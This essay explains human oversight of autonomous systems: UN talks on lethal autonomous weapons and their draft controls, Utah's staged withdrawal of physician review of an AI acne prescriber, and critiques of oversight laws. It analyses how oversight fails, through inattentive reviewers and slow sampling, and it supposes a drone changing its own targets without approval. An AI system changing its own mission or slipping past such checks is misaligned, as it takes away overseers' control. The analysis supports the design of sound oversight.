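No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules, but not on whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will choose its legal form afterwards. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so the United States, which prefers voluntary norms, and Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, could prevent treaty negotiations.

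The experts had agreed in September on a list of elements for such rules. The list describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts need only be "operating together". In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, the part that picks the target may change during the battle, so people may not know in advance which combination of parts they are supposed to control.

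The agreed elements also call for human judgement and control. An earlier draft by the same experts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists what states should do to ensure it. Among other things, they should

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
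- ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

Suppose a drone that learns during its mission finds missiles on several lorries parked near radars and concludes that every lorry near a radar is a target. Under the draft's machine-learning clause, a person would have to approve that change before the drone could act on it.

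Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports concerns about the word "significantly". These concerns are justified because many small changes can add up to a large one, as with the payments that grew by 1% a day. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urges states to keep the principle that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission.

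Several governments want looser wording. At a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria's delegate complained that last-minute changes had removed important paragraphs from the experts' report. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control".

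The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules on targets as well as on supervision. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such objects stay military, unlike a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians when the weapon strikes. A narrow target list therefore leaves fewer mistakes for a supervisor to catch.

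### Withdrawing a doctor in stages

Utah is testing rules that withdraw human oversight in stages. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

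The physician is in the loop at the start. In the second stage, a physician who reviews decisions the same evening can still stop most harm, because patients use these treatments for weeks. A physician who reviews the decisions a month later can only influence future prescriptions.

If the physician finds no serious errors among 100 or 500 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as this table shows, at the usual 95% confidence level.

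| Patients without a detected error | Highest plausible error rate if the physician catches every error | If the physician catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

For mild side effects from a skin cream, 3% may be acceptable, particularly if someone can change the prescription the next day. The same evidence would be far too weak for a heart drug. Utah was sensible to start with a condition for which most mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

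The last column matters because a tired physician who misses errors can make an unsafe system look safe. Before moving from approval to later review, the people running the scheme should measure how many planted errors the physician catches. They should also wait for some treatment results, because an approval shows only that a physician found the prescription plausible. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so a physician could approve 100 prescriptions before anybody knows whether they helped.

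Before physicians switch from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample, they need evidence about unusual patients. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy. If only five of the first 500 patients are pregnant, an excellent overall record is very little evidence of how the system treats pregnant patients. A physician could keep reviewing all such cases and sample the rest.

A weekly sample also detects new faults slowly. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, the physician checks 50 at random, and an update introduces an error that affects 1% of patients. Each week's sample has about a 40% chance of including an affected patient. It takes six weeks of samples to reach a 95% chance of including one, and by then about 60 patients have received a faulty prescription. An update should therefore send the scheme back at least one stage, since the earlier results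 came from a different version.

### Criticisms of oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. If a benefits office uses a biased program, it can deflect complaints by pointing to the official who has the final say. Businesses may be similarly reassured by human oversight. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see it as a panacea.

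Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before they use the algorithm.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 is only one of its safeguards. The article directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data, accuracy and robustness, so an official's signature can't legally excuse an inaccurate system. No one yet knows whether regulators will insist on this, because enforcement of these duties is still a year away. Green is still right to demand evidence, and an organisation that can't show its overseers catch errors shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

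In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price dispute a different assumption. Lawmakers often suppose that pairing a person with a machine combines the machine's speed and consistency with the person's judgement. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the combination may have the weaknesses of both, as when a program that can decide in a second waits an hour for a reviewer who approves everything.

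"Humans in the Loop" (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) asks lawmakers to specify why a person should be involved in an automated decision, and distinguishes nine roles that person can play. These include correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, slowing a process down and taking responsibility.

Someone who has lost a benefit may deserve a hearing from a person even if the hearing seldom changes the result, which helps to answer critics who judge oversight only by accuracy. Article 22 of the GDPR is easier to defend on this ground than as a way to catch mistakes. The working conditions people need for oversight depend on their role. An appeals officer needs time to listen and the authority to reverse a decision, whereas a nurse who supervises an automatic drug pump needs an alarm and a switch.

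Taking responsibility is the most troubling role, because a company might keep a person around mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator with little real control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers.

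In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had been looking at her phone, but Uber's arrangements had made inattention likely.

Abolishing the supervisor's role wouldn't settle who is responsible for harm, and might leave nobody accountable. The Geneva draft rightly states that responsibility can't pass to machines, but someone must still decide which people should bear it. A fair rule would hold the supervisor responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. Otherwise, responsibility should fall on whoever designed the supervisor's job.

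European law is placing more responsibility on the makers of autonomous systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make oversight workable. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, let injured people claim compensation from the makers of defective software. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. Criminal charges may still tend to fall on the person who was in a position to stop the system, because that person's mistake is usually the easiest to prove.
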